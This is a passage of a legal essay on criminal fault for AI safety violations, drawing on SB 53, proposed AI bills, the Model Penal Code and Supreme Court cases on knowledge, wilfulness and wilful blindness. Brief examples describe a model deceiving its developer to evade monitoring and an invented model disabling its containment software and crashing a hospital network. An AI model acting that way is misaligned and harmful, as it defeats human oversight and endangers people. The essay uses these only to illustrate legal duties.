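# Criminal fault for AI safety violations: false certification, ignored warnings and failure to halt

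## AI safety duties and the basic terms of criminal fault

Criminal fault is the link a prosecutor must prove between a forbidden act and the state of mind of the person who did it. Lawyers call this state of mind *mens rea*, and it covers what the accused intended, knew, suspected or should have realised. Legislatures use it to separate accidents from crimes, and lesser crimes from more serious ones.

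California and the European Union now impose legal safety duties on the companies that train the most capable AI models, which legislators call frontier developers. The penalties are mainly fines on the company. In October 2026 Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed a harsher law, the AI Agent Accountability Act. As described in MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, the bill would make the developer of an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) criminally liable for leaving out reasonable safeguards when the developer "knew, or had reason to know" that the agent could hack. Murphy said that the heads of big AI companies would have to develop responsibly or "face prison time". According to that summary, the bill would impose criminal liability both on developers that knew and on those that merely had reason to know,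 although their moral positions are quite different.

### Four duties

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, covers frontier developers, meaning those that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in an archive of AI laws, these developers may not make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage that risk. Catastrophic risk means, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and may not misstate how far they comply with it.

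Legislators amended the bill to exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances, according to a bill analysis from the California State Assembly. A statement must meet both conditions, so a sincere but unreasonable one is still a violation. The duty therefore covers carelessness as well as lying.

The same law attaches legal consequences to documents that developers used to publish by choice. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a developer can meet its disclosure duties through a system card, the technical report that accompanies a new model. A false statement about catastrophic risk in a system card can now cost the company money. In New York, a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to personally certify the company's filings, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes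 $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*.

SB 53 also requires developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Reportable incidents include a loss of control that injures someone. They also include cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the time limit runs from discovery, a developer that avoids looking for incidents also delays its duty to report them.

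The clearest example of a duty to keep a model stoppable is a proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which would require large developers to maintain the technical means to cut off users and shut a model down. A duty to stop a model is separate, and can come from an official or directly from a statute. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. In the United States, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, would pause advanced AI development across the industry until a new federal regulator is running. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and what would justify using it. This uncertainty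 matters more for a crime than for a fine, because it is unfair to imprison someone for disobeying an order whose authority or scope is unclear.

A company can break any of these duties by accident, through carelessness or on purpose. The cases below are invented.

| Duty | Accidental | Careless | Deliberate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe safety measures truthfully | A hidden fault in a testing tool produces a wrong score, which the company publishes | The company publishes last year's score for a changed model because nobody reran the test | A manager deletes the failed runs before publication |
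| Report incidents | A supplier's outage swallows the alert | The alert sits for three weeks in a mailbox that nobody reads | Managers relabel the incident as a test so that no report is due |
| Keep the ability to shut a model down | A well-tested switch fails because of an unknown hardware defect | Engineers rebuild the serving system and forget to retest the switch | Executives have the switch disabled to avoid interruptions for customers |
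| Stop when required | One copy keeps running in a data centre that a thorough search missed | Staff close the public service and never check for internal copies | Executives rename the model and carry on training |

The three cases in each row look much alike from outside, whether the result is a wrong number, a missing report, a switch that doesn't work or a model that is still running. An investigator has to go to messages, logs and witnesses to tell the cases apart.

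### From a breach to a crime

American lawyers usually work with the definitions in the *Model Penal Code*. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. The Code is not law, but *Stated Culpability Requirements* (England, 2022) counts 25 states whose fault provisions show its influence, and describes those provisions as the Code's most significant influence on American criminal law.

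Under the Code, the facts that make up an offence can be conduct, surrounding circumstances or a result. In an offence of signing a false safety certificate, the signing is conduct and the falsity is a circumstance. The offence requires no result, so it is complete on signing, even if the model never hurts anyone. An offence of causing death through an unsafe release requires a death and proof that the release caused it.

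The required state of mind can differ from one element of an offence to the next. In MeriTalk's summary, the Hawley–Murphy bill covers operators who "knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes" hacking damage. Read literally, this requires knowledge by the operator and recklessness by the software. Since recklessness in criminal law means a person's awareness of a risk, a court would have to decide whose awareness counts. If an offence has only one fault word, the Code applies it to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. Under that rule, "knowingly signs a false certificate" requires the signer to know that the certificate is false, not just that they are signing it. England finds that this rule has caused problems in the case law, so a drafter has good reason to state expressly that the signer must know the certificate is false.

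Failing to act is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to act. The Code allows liability for an omission alone if the offence expressly covers omissions or another law imposes the duty, and only if the person was physically able to act. An engineer who suspects that a rival company's model is dangerous can therefore keep quiet without committing an offence. A developer that fails to report a critical safety incident breaches its duty under SB 53, and a legislature could make that failure a crime. But SB 53 places this duty on the developer. It protects certain employees who speak up without requiring them to do so, so an offence aimed at individuals would have to specify who is personally required to report.

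The condition of physical ability is also a reason to have a duty to maintain a shutdown mechanism, separate from the duty to stop. A company that never built the mechanism could truthfully plead that it had no means of complying with a shutdown order.

A failure to halt often consists of acts, such as continuing to train a model or sell access to it, rather than an omission. The omission rule matters when the model is already running and the complaint is that nobody switched it off.

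### One release, five levels of fault

The Model Penal Code has four levels of fault: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* ranks them in that order, from most to least culpable. It describes them as advice to legislatures, which were to drop older words that had no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously". Strict liability, which requires no proof of a guilty state of mind, is below all four.

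Suppose testers find, two weeks before launch, that a model sometimes disables the monitoring software meant to contain it. Engineers write a fix, but nobody confirms that it works. The head of product approves the release. The model later brings down a hospital's network, and a patient dies.

She acted purposely as to the death only if her conscious object was to cause it, which will almost never be true of a product launch. The Code defines knowledge differently for circumstances and for results. She knew the relevant circumstance if she was aware that the safety finding was unresolved. She knowingly caused the death only if she was aware that a death was "practically certain", and an executive can easily know about the finding while being far from certain that anyone will die.

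Recklessness fits more of the cases that worry people. Someone responsible for releasing a model is reckless if she read a safety finding, understood that the fix might not hold, and released the model anyway because a competitor was launching that week. The prosecutor would have to prove that she consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and that doing so was a gross deviation from what a law-abiding person would have done in her situation. The word "unjustifiable" leaves room for argument, since releasing the same model, with the finding still open, to thirty vetted testers under a second monitoring system might be justifiable.

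If she never opened the test report, she was unaware of the risk and so cannot have been reckless. She may have been negligent if she should have been aware of it. For negligence, the Code again requires a gross deviation, this time from the care a reasonable person would take. Civil negligence requires less. *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) describes a failure to exercise reasonable care as enough, so a company may have to pay damages for a lapse even if no one committed a crime.

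If she had instead read the report, demanded a retest and received a forged all-clear from a subordinate, she would still be guilty under a strict liability offence of releasing a model with an unresolved finding. The Code confines strict liability to "violations", a petty class of offence that carries no prison term, and to offences in other statutes where the legislature plainly intended it. New Hampshire enacted much the same division. The New Hampshire General Court's *General Requirements of Culpability* requires one of the four levels of culpability for murder, felonies and misdemeanours, and none for a violation.

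Several of the Code's supporting rules bear on how such a case would come out:

- If an offence has no stated fault level, the prosecutor must prove at least recklessness.
- Awareness of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist. An executive who suspects that the fix failed, and takes care not to ask, gets little help from having no confirmation.
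- Ignorance of the law is normally no excuse, with a narrow defence for someone who reasonably relied on an official statement of the law that later proved wrong.
- Acting knowingly is normally enough for an offence that requires "wilful" conduct, though courts outside the Code often read that word differently.
- Where the grade of an offence depends on fault, the lowest level proved for any material element sets the grade. The head of product who knew of the finding but was only reckless about the death would face the reckless grade.

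Under these rules, an honest mistake of fact is a defence when it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires, so the choice of fault level determines which honest mistakes excuse a defendant. A sincere belief that the fix worked, even a foolish one, defeats a charge of knowingly releasing an unfixed model. The same belief may not be a defence to a charge of negligence, and it is irrelevant under strict liability.

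Erdélyi and Erdélyi raise a difficulty particular to AI. They argue that foreseeability plays a part in every kind of legal liability, and that some machine-learning systems behave in ways nobody can foresee in the legal sense. If so, a developer could often say that no reasonable person would have seen the harm coming. That argument is much weaker where the company's own testers had already described the behaviour in writing, at least for harms of the kind they described.

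### Fines, convictions and who bears them

SB 53 carries a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. In an American civil case, the claimant usually has to show that a claim is more likely true than not. A criminal prosecutor has to prove every element of the offence beyond reasonable doubt, and if the offence requires knowledge, that includes what a particular person knew at the time.

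An agency can impose an administrative fine without first going to trial. It investigates, gives the company a hearing and sets the amount, and judges become involved only if the company challenges the result. The AI Kill Switch Act would work this way, with the company's "degree of culpability" as one factor in the amount. Most criminal convictions, by contrast, require proof of fault.

A criminal conviction also has different consequences from a civil penalty. A $1 million penalty under SB 53 is about 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in the law's large-developer class. A criminal court can also fine a company, but a conviction adds public condemnation and can cost the company government contracts. Only people can be imprisoned, so Murphy's remark about prison can only concern those who run AI companies. SB 53 penalizes only the company, so an officer who approved a false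 statement pays nothing under it.

Because a company has no mind of its own, the law attributes to it the fault of people who act for it. US federal courts do this broadly. Since the Supreme Court's 1909 decision in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States*, a company has been liable for a crime that an employee of any rank commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. Courts have convicted companies even when the employees were defying express instructions. English law is narrower. Traditionally a company was guilty only if someone who represented its "directing mind and will" committed the offence, but Parliament relaxed this test for economic crimes from 26 December 2023 (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Corporate criminal liability*). Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 extends the relaxed test to every offence from 29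 June 2026, and according to O'Melveny's *Section 250 Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) it also reaches certain non-UK companies. Under that test, a company is guilty if a senior manager commits an offence within the actual or apparent scope of his or her authority. Withers' *Crime and Policing Act 2026* notes that senior managers are identified by function rather than job title, as people with a significant role in running the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The prosecutor need not show that the company authorised the act or knew of it, and good compliance procedures are no defence (Hargreaves, *Section 250*, 2026).

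If a junior engineer at an AI developer falsifies a safety test to help the company meet a launch date, a US federal prosecutor can charge the company based on that engineer's guilt. An English prosecutor would normally need to prove that a senior manager was guilty, and might find that the managers had believed the false results.

A legislature that wants criminal penalties for breaching these duties must decide three things. The first is how far the maximum penalty should rise between a careless release, a reckless one and a knowing one, and whether actual harm should raise it further. The second is whether signing a false safety certificate is enough to complete the crime, and whether the signer must have known it was false or need only have failed to check. The third is what notice should make later inaction criminal. Notice is information about a risk that has provably reached a person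 or company. A warning from an employee, an outside tester or a regulator could be enough, or the law could require a binding order to stop.

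## How courts interpret knowing, wilful and reckless conduct

American judges have argued for more than a century about what "knowingly" and "wilfully" mean in criminal statutes. The Supreme Court cases below concern subjects such as painkillers, handguns and income tax, and none concerns AI. A federal court interpreting a new AI safety offence would still start from them, because Congress uses the same few fault words in many statutes and often leaves them undefined.

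### Knowing the facts and knowing the rule

Around 1970, a chemical company shipped sulfuric acid without writing "Corrosive Liquid" on the shipping papers, as a federal regulation required. Anyone who "knowingly violates any such regulation" faced a fine of up to $1,000, a year in prison, or both. The trial judge dismissed the charge because he thought it did not describe a knowing violation of the regulation. The U.S. Supreme Court reinstated the charge by six votes to three in *United States v. International Minerals & Chemical Corp.* (1971).

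Justice William Douglas, writing for the majority, held that "knowingly" refers to the facts. A person who honestly thinks he is shipping distilled water is not guilty if the drum turns out to contain acid, but a person who knows it is acid is guilty even if he has never heard of the labelling rule. Douglas thought this was fair because anyone who handles dangerous products should expect regulations to cover them. For products such as pencils, dental floss and paper clips, he thought that punishing someone who did not know the rule might be unconstitutional.

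Justice Potter Stewart dissented, with two colleagues. Regulators had asked Congress to delete "knowingly" or replace it with a weaker phrase, and in 1960 Congress had kept the word. Stewart thought the majority was giving prosecutors the change that Congress had refused to make. He expected the decision to matter little to regular shippers, since jurors would readily infer that people in the trade know its rules, but to hurt the person who sends one such package in a lifetime and leaves the paperwork to the carrier.

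A frontier developer is like Stewart's regular shipper. A company that employs lawyers to follow AI legislation will struggle to convince a jury that it had never heard of the safety rules. A student who adapts a freely available model at home is more like the casual shipper. A legislature that wanted to cover both would need to consider whether the same fault word suits them.

Many AI duties are also vaguer than a duty to write two words on a form. The Hawley–Murphy bill, for example, refers to "reasonable safeguards". Douglas discussed an earlier case, *Boyce Motor Lines v. United States* (1952), about a rule that drivers carrying explosives should avoid tunnels and crowded places "so far as practicable". The Court upheld the rule partly because of the word "knowingly". Prosecutors had to prove that a safer and commercially practicable route existed, and that the company either knew of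 it and deliberately took the more dangerous one or wilfully neglected its duty to look for an alternative. On the same reasoning, a prosecutor who accused a developer of knowingly leaving out reasonable safeguards would have to name a practicable safeguard and prove that the developer knew about it or purposely failed to look. An offence that also covers developers with only "reason to know" gives them much less protection against a vague standard.

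Half a century after the acid case, the Court had to decide which parts of a statute the word "knowingly" applies to. Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Kahn were doctors serving sentences of more than 20 years for unlawful prescribing. The statute forbids anyone, "except as authorized", to "knowingly or intentionally" dispense controlled drugs, and a regulation authorises a prescription only if a doctor issues it for a legitimate medical purpose in the usual course of practice. Both men knew they were writing prescriptions but denied knowing that the prescriptions fell outside their authority.

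In *Ruan v. United States* (2022), the Court held that "knowingly" also applies to the lack of authority. Once a doctor produces some evidence that he had authority, the prosecutor must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he knew he was acting without it, or intended to. The majority reasoned that authority separates this crime from ordinary medicine, and noted that the regulation is vague and the penalties are heavy. It rejected the government's proposed compromise, under which a doctor would be guilty if he made no objectively reasonable effort to stay within professional bounds, because guilt would then depend on the mental state of a hypothetical reasonable doctor. Justice Samuel Alito disagreed with the reasoning and would have treated authorisation as a defence for the accused to prove, but he too would have protected a doctor who acted in good faith, even if he prescribed badly.

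*Ruan* and *International Minerals* can be reconciled, though not easily. Whether a drum contains acid is a question of fact independent of the labelling rule, whereas whether a prescription is authorised is partly a question of law, and the statute makes it part of the definition of the crime. The maximum penalties were also very different. The drafters of an AI offence can therefore influence which case a court follows. A crime of "knowingly violating a safety regulation", with a maximum sentence of one year, resembles *International Minerals*. A crime of "knowingly releasing a model except as authorised", with a maximum of ten years, resembles *Ruan*, and an executive who sincerely believed she had authority would probably be acquitted.

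### What "wilfully" adds

In *Bryan v. United States* (1998), the US Supreme Court held that a person acts "wilfully" if he knows that his conduct is unlawful, even if he does not know which law he is breaking. Sillasse Bryan had been convicted of wilfully dealing in firearms without a federal licence. He used other people to buy pistols for him in Ohio, promised them he would file off the serial numbers, and sold the guns on street corners in Brooklyn. Prosecutors had no evidence that he knew federal law required a licence, but the Court upheld his conviction. His precautions showed that he knew his conduct was unlawful, since an honest dealer has no reason to file off serial numbers. The Court contrasted this with "knowingly", which normally requires only that a person know the facts, not that he know his conduct is unlawful.

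Tax law has a more demanding test of wilfulness. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing tax returns after attending seminars run by a group that regarded the tax system as unconstitutional. He testified that he sincerely believed wages were not income. The trial judge told the jury that an honest but unreasonable belief was no defence, and the jury convicted him. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that wilfulness in tax crimes means a "voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty", and that someone who sincerely misunderstands the law does not know his duty, however unreasonable the misunderstanding.

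The jury was free to disbelieve Cheek. He had taken part in at least four civil cases in which courts rejected arguments like his, and a lawyer had warned him that judges considered his claim about wages frivolous. Justice Harry Blackmun still dissented, fearing that the decision would encourage people to cling to frivolous readings of the law in the hope that a jury would find them sincere.

The Court took a similar approach to people who split up cash transactions so that banks would not have to report them. In *Ratzlaf v. United States*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1994) required proof that the defendant knew the splitting was unlawful. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sample Instruction* explains that he had to know about both the bank's duty to report transactions above $10,000 and his own duty. Before that ruling, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Structuring*, one appeals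 court had accepted reckless disregard of the duty as enough to convict. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement from this offence later in 1994, which shows that a legislature can quickly change the law if it dislikes the Court's reading of a fault word.

In civil statutes, "wilfully" can have a weaker meaning than in criminal ones. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires insurers to notify customers when they charge them more because of their credit reports. Safeco did not notify new customers, reasoning that a first quotation could not be an "increase". In *Safeco Ins. Co. of America v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a company wilfully violates this law if it recklessly disregards its duty. The test for recklessness is objective and requires an unjustifiably high risk that the company either knew of or should have known of because it was so obvious. Safeco still won, and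 WilmerHale's *Supreme Court Decision Regarding Standard for “Willful” Violations of the FCRA* summarises the result as protecting a reading that is wrong but not "objectively unreasonable".

*Safeco* creates two problems for anyone drafting an AI law. First, under *Safeco* a company can be reckless about a risk it never noticed, whereas the Model Penal Code requires awareness of the risk. A bill that punishes "reckless" releases should therefore define the word. Second, *Safeco* seems to let companies rely on a reasonable reading of the law that their lawyers invented after the event. In *United States ex rel. Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Court rejected that approach for the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. It held that liability under the Act depends on what the defendant believed at the time.

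### An officer who misreads a technical rule

Suppose a rule forbids companies to release a "substantially modified" model without a new safety evaluation. One company connects a model that has passed its evaluation to tools for running code on other people's computers. The officer in charge thinks "modified" refers to the model's trained parameters, which have not changed, and approves the release without a new evaluation. A court later decides that the rule covers added tools.

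The table gives the likely outcome for her under each meaning, assuming the jury believes her. The last column is for a different officer, who knows that the release is illegal but does not know which rule it breaks.

| Meaning of the fault word | Sincere and reasonable misreading | Sincere but unreasonable misreading | Knows it is illegal, but not why |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Knowingly", as to facts (*International Minerals*) | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |
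| "Knowingly", as to authority (*Ruan*) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Probably guilty |
| "Wilfully", as to unlawfulness (*Bryan*) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| "Wilfully", as to the specific duty (*Cheek*, *Ratzlaf*) | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| "Wilfully", as civil reckless disregard (*Safeco*) | Not liable | Liable | Probably liable |

The top row is harsh on her because the only facts that matter are that she had added the tools and that nobody had repeated the evaluation, and she knew both. If she also signed a certificate that the model had passed every required evaluation, she has a better defence to a charge of knowingly making a false statement. Whether the certificate is true depends on what the rule requires, and because she misread the rule, she thought the certificate was true. The same mistake could therefore leave her guilty over the release but not over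 the certificate.

Her defence of misunderstanding becomes much weaker if somebody corrected her. If the regulator or a company lawyer had written to her that added tools count, a jury could conclude that she knew. The defence is strongest for new rules that nobody has yet interpreted, which include most AI safety rules in 2026.

If Congress wrote "wilfully" into an AI safety offence without defining it, a court would have to choose between *Bryan* and *Cheek*. The *Bryan* majority explained the tax and cash cases as involving "highly technical statutes" that might catch people engaged in apparently innocent conduct. AI safety rules are also technical, and releasing software is ordinary conduct for a software company, so a defendant would have a reasonable argument for the stricter *Cheek* test. But the Court adopted that test to protect the average citizen from a complex tax code. *Bryan*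 seems a better fit for rules that apply to a small class of large companies, though the question remains open.

The Ninth Circuit's *Willfully*, a note for trial judges on explaining the word to juries, shows how hard it can be to predict which meaning a court will apply. In the circuit's securities fraud cases, a defendant must know that the act is wrongful, but not that it is unlawful. In a payroll tax case, the defendant had to violate a legal duty he knew about, and in a health-care fraud case, he had to know that his conduct was unlawful. Defining the word in the statute would avoid years of litigation over its meaning.

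### Disobeying an order one believes invalid

Cheek also argued that the tax laws were unconstitutional and so could not impose a duty on him. A company that ignored an order to stop might make a similar argument. The majority rejected Cheek's argument because someone who decides that a law is invalid understands what it requires. Cheek could have paid the tax and sued for a refund, or gone to the Tax Court without paying. He did neither in some of the years at issue, and the majority held that he had to take the risk of being wrong.

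Justice Antonin Scalia thought this reasoning made no sense, because a person who sincerely believes that a law is void does not believe that he has a duty under it. He added that if the reasoning applied to statutes, it would also apply to regulations and official rulings that a taxpayer considered unlawful.

Scalia meant this as a warning, but it is useful for enforcing a halt order. An executive who reads the order, decides that the regulator has exceeded its powers and carries on training has the same kind of knowledge as Cheek. On the majority's reasoning, her sincerity would not be a defence. But that reasoning depends on her having had another way to contest the order. The majority relied on the procedures that let taxpayers contest their bills, and distinguished an older case in which a man had claimed a privilege against answering questions and the tax laws gave him no such procedure.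 If a halt order took effect at once and no court could review it for months, a judge might be more sympathetic to an executive who disobeyed it. A law that makes such disobedience a crime should therefore also let the company challenge the order quickly.

### A manager who cancels the evaluation

A company might try to protect its managers from liability by keeping them ignorant. The Supreme Court considered an early example in *Spurr v. United States* (1899), which concerned a law against wilfully certifying a cheque when the customer's account held too little money. The Court said that a bank officer who purposely kept himself ignorant of the balance would violate the law. Signing a safety certificate is much like certifying a cheque, since other people rely on both without checking for themselves.

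The modern test for wilful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, wanted to make a deep fryer for an American customer. It bought a successful fryer made by SEB, a French company, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. Pentalpha bought the fryer in Hong Kong, where the product carried no US patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him it had copied the fryer. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and gave a favourable opinion. The Court could see no reason for withholding the information except to let Pentalpha later deny knowing about a patent.

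A person is wilfully blind under this test if two things are true:

1. She believes that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. She takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The law then treats her as knowing the fact. The Court meant this standard to be harder to prove than recklessness, which requires only awareness of a substantial and unjustified risk. The lower court in *Global-Tech* had asked only whether Pentalpha was deliberately indifferent to a known risk. The Supreme Court rejected that test because a known risk may fall well short of a high probability, and because a person can be indifferent without trying to avoid the truth.

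Suppose a manager cancels an evaluation of whether a model can break into protected computer systems, because the result would be unwelcome. Whether she is wilfully blind depends on what she already believed.

If a pilot test had succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts, and she cancelled the full evaluation with a message saying she did not want the number on record, a jury could easily find that both parts of the test were met. If she had seen no results and put the chance of a dangerous capability at one in ten, the first part is not met, though she may still be reckless if that was a substantial and unjustified risk to take. If she had seen the pilot results but cancelled because the company ran out of computing time, the second part is doubtful, because she was not trying to stay ignorant. If nobody ever planned an evaluation, a prosecutor would struggle to identify a deliberate action.

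That last result is awkward because a company that plans a thorough evaluation and cancels it is more exposed to criminal liability than one that never plans an evaluation. A legal duty to carry out the evaluation would remove the difference, because a manager who skipped it would knowingly break the duty, whatever she believed about the model.

If the manager later certifies that the evaluation took place, she is lying, because she cancelled it herself, and a prosecutor can prove this without a theory of wilful blindness. The prosecutor needs that theory only if the certificate makes a claim about the model, such as that it cannot break into protected systems.

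An AI developer could treat an outside evaluator as Pentalpha treated its lawyer, by giving the evaluator a weaker version of the model and then relying on the clean report. If the developer strongly suspected that the full version was dangerous, this would be good evidence that it was avoiding the truth.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, dissenting in *Global-Tech*, pointed out that someone can believe a fact is highly probable and still conclude that it is untrue, and he did not see how such a person could be said to know it. He also doubted that wilful blindness is always as blameworthy as knowledge, and questioned whether a defence lawyer who avoids learning that a client is lying in court is as bad as one who arranges the lie. Kennedy thought that a legislature should decide this, especially since the Court had decided a civil case without hearing from criminal defence lawyers. The Congressional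 Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) describes *Global-Tech* as the Court's first holding that wilful blindness can replace actual knowledge, and says that the holding may apply to all federal crimes involving knowledge. An AI statute that expressly defined wilful blindness would meet Kennedy's objection that judges were extending the meaning of knowledge by themselves.

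### Concealment as a separate wrong

When a company breaks a safety rule and hides the breach, federal law punishes the concealment separately, even if the breach itself carries only a civil penalty. Concealment deprives officials of the chance to act, which can matter more than the original breach.

Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime, in any matter within the jurisdiction of a branch of the federal government, to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement, use a document knowing that it contains one, or conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". A fact is material if it could naturally influence an official decision, so the prosecutor need not show that the lie fooled anyone. The usual maximum is five years in prison, rising to eight in cases connected with terrorism and certain sexual and trafficking offences. Since 2014 the Justice Department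 has accepted that "wilfully" in this section means knowing that the conduct is unlawful, as in *Bryan*.

Section 1001 covers only false statements on federal matters, so a false safety report that an AI developer sends only to a California agency is normally outside it. But in *United States v. Yermian* (1984), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors need not prove the defendant knew a federal agency would use his false statement. He worked for a defence contractor and had lied on a security form that he gave to his employer. Section 1001 could similarly apply to an AI company that gave false results to a private auditor collecting them for a federal agency.

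Section 1519 punishes evidence tampering with up to 20 years in prison. The prosecutor must prove that the defendant knowingly altered, destroyed, concealed or falsified a record, document or tangible object, and did so intending to obstruct or influence a federal investigation or the proper administration of a federal matter. The investigation need not have begun, because the section includes acts done "in contemplation" of one. In *Yates v. United States* (2015), the Court held that a "tangible object" must be something people use to record or preserve information, and overturned the conviction of a fisherman who had thrown undersized fish overboard. A server containing test logs would clearly qualify.

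Whether deleting records violates section 1519 depends on intent. An engineer who deletes old test runs to free disk space does not violate it, even if an agency later wants them. Deleting the same runs to keep a federal agency from finding them carries up to 20 years in prison, and it is no defence that the model was safe. The maximum for an ordinary lie to the government is five years.

Silence is harder to punish. In *United States v. Safavian* (2008), an official had asked for ethics advice about a golf trip with a lobbyist and left out relevant facts. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., overturned his concealment convictions because no law specifically required him to disclose those facts. A developer that discovers a dangerous capability and tells nobody is likewise safe from a concealment charge unless a law requires it to report. California's incident-reporting rule creates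 this kind of specific duty, though to a state agency.

A half-truth can be accurate in every word, as when a report lists nine successful tests and omits a tenth that failed. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that a misleading but literally true answer is not perjury, and several appeals courts apply the same idea to section 1001. The signer should therefore have to state in the certificate that the list of tests is complete, so that leaving out the failed test makes the certificate false.

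Concealment also helps prove what the defendant knew, as Bryan's promise to file off serial numbers did. But if the prosecution uses it to prove a knowing breach and also charges it as a separate crime, the sentencing judge should take care that the defendant does not get two long sentences for much the same behaviour.

### Whether fault should decide the penalty

The simplest reason to set higher maximum penalties for worse states of mind is that they make the offender more blameworthy. A manager who deletes a failed test chooses to expose other people to a danger she knows about, unlike a manager who missed the email about it. In *International Minerals*, Douglas quoted an earlier opinion that called this idea "universal and persistent in mature systems of law". But state of mind alone is a poor measure of blame. An executive who consciously takes a one-in-twenty chance of a mass-casualty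 attack is reckless, while a clerk who deliberately files a form a day late acts knowingly, which is the higher grade. Hardly anyone would punish the clerk more. Grading penalties by state of mind makes sense when the acts are similarly dangerous.

Fair warning is a separate reason to require knowledge. A person who could not have known the facts or the rule has no chance to avoid prison by obeying. This argument is strongest for small developers and new rules, and much weaker for a large company when a regulator has already explained the rule to it in writing.

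Deterrence is a reason to grade penalties by fault, because criminal threats that are too broad can do harm. In *Ruan*, the Court worried about "overdeterrence", where doctors refuse to write proper prescriptions for fear of crossing a vague criminal line. A safety officer who could go to prison for an honest misjudgement might likewise refuse to sign anything, or leave the job to somebody less careful. A high maximum sentence for knowing violations creates less of this problem, because people can usually tell when they are lying.

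Prosecutors have long complained that these distinctions are hard to prove. A Senate committee reported in 1959 that the need to prove knowledge of the regulations had made cases about dangerous cargo "extremely difficult". In *Ruan* the government warned that bad doctors would escape by claiming eccentric views of their own authority. The justices replied that juries can infer knowledge from circumstances, as they do in many other crimes. The law does allow that inference, but the justices were predicting that juries would draw it, just as Blackmun was making a prediction when he feared that frivolous defences would multiply after *Cheek*. The opinions do not count the cases that prosecutors declined to bring or lost at trial, and appeals are an unrepresentative sample because they leave out investigations that ended in a settlement or in no action. Estimating how often prosecutors can prove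 what the law requires therefore takes other kinds of evidence.

Grading also means that prosecutors must prove more to obtain each higher maximum sentence. Under *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), a jury must find beyond reasonable doubt any fact, other than a previous conviction, that raises the maximum sentence. If knowledge doubles the maximum for an unsafe release, prosecutors cannot leave that question to the judge at sentencing.

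AI companies keep many messages and logs, which should help prosecutors, but the relevant knowledge is often divided among employees. An engineer may know that the test failed and a lawyer may know that the rule forbids release, while the executive who approves the release knows neither. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to convict a company by adding together what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to follow that decision, and the method cannot be used to imprison the executive.

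The more serious objection to grading offences by mental state is that it rewards ignorance. If knowledge brings the longest sentence, a rational executive will ask for fewer test results and discourage people from writing to her about them. Wilful blindness applies only if she already suspects the truth and takes steps to avoid confirming it. An executive who arranges from the start never to hear bad news may have no specific suspicion to confirm.

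A lesser offence of negligence would cover her, but it would also cover people who were merely disorganised. A narrower remedy is to require the person who signs a safety certificate to read the evaluation results first and to state in the certificate that she has done so. If she then signs without reading them, she knows that her statement is false, even though she may know nothing about the model's dangers.

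## How existing safety statutes grade offences

Congress and the UK Parliament have set criminal penalties for polluters, mine operators, employers, car makers and the executives who sign company accounts. Depending on the statute, the maximum sentence rises with what the offender knew, or if they signed a false certificate, disobeyed an order or meant to mislead a regulator, or if someone died. These maximums show how legislators ranked the wrongs, but not whether prosecutors ever bring charges.

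### Four grades of water pollution

The Clean Water Act is the main US law against polluting rivers, lakes and coastal waters. A factory normally needs a permit to discharge waste, and the permit limits what the waste may contain. The Act's criminal penalties are in section 1319 of the U.S. Code's *Title 33—Navigation and Navigable Waters*.

Suppose a factory's treatment unit fails, and untreated waste flows into a river for ten days. The plant manager's maximum sentence depends on what he knew and what he wrote down:

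- **Negligent violation.** He did not know about the failure because he had skipped the inspections. He faces a fine of $2,500 to $25,000 for each day, up to one year in prison, or both.
- **Knowing violation.** He knew that untreated waste was leaving the plant and kept it running. The fine is $5,000 to $50,000 for each day, and the maximum prison term is three years.
- **Knowing endangerment.** He also knew that he was putting someone in imminent danger of death or serious bodily injury, such as divers repairing a pipe just downstream. He faces up to 15 years and $250,000, and a company faces up to $1 million.
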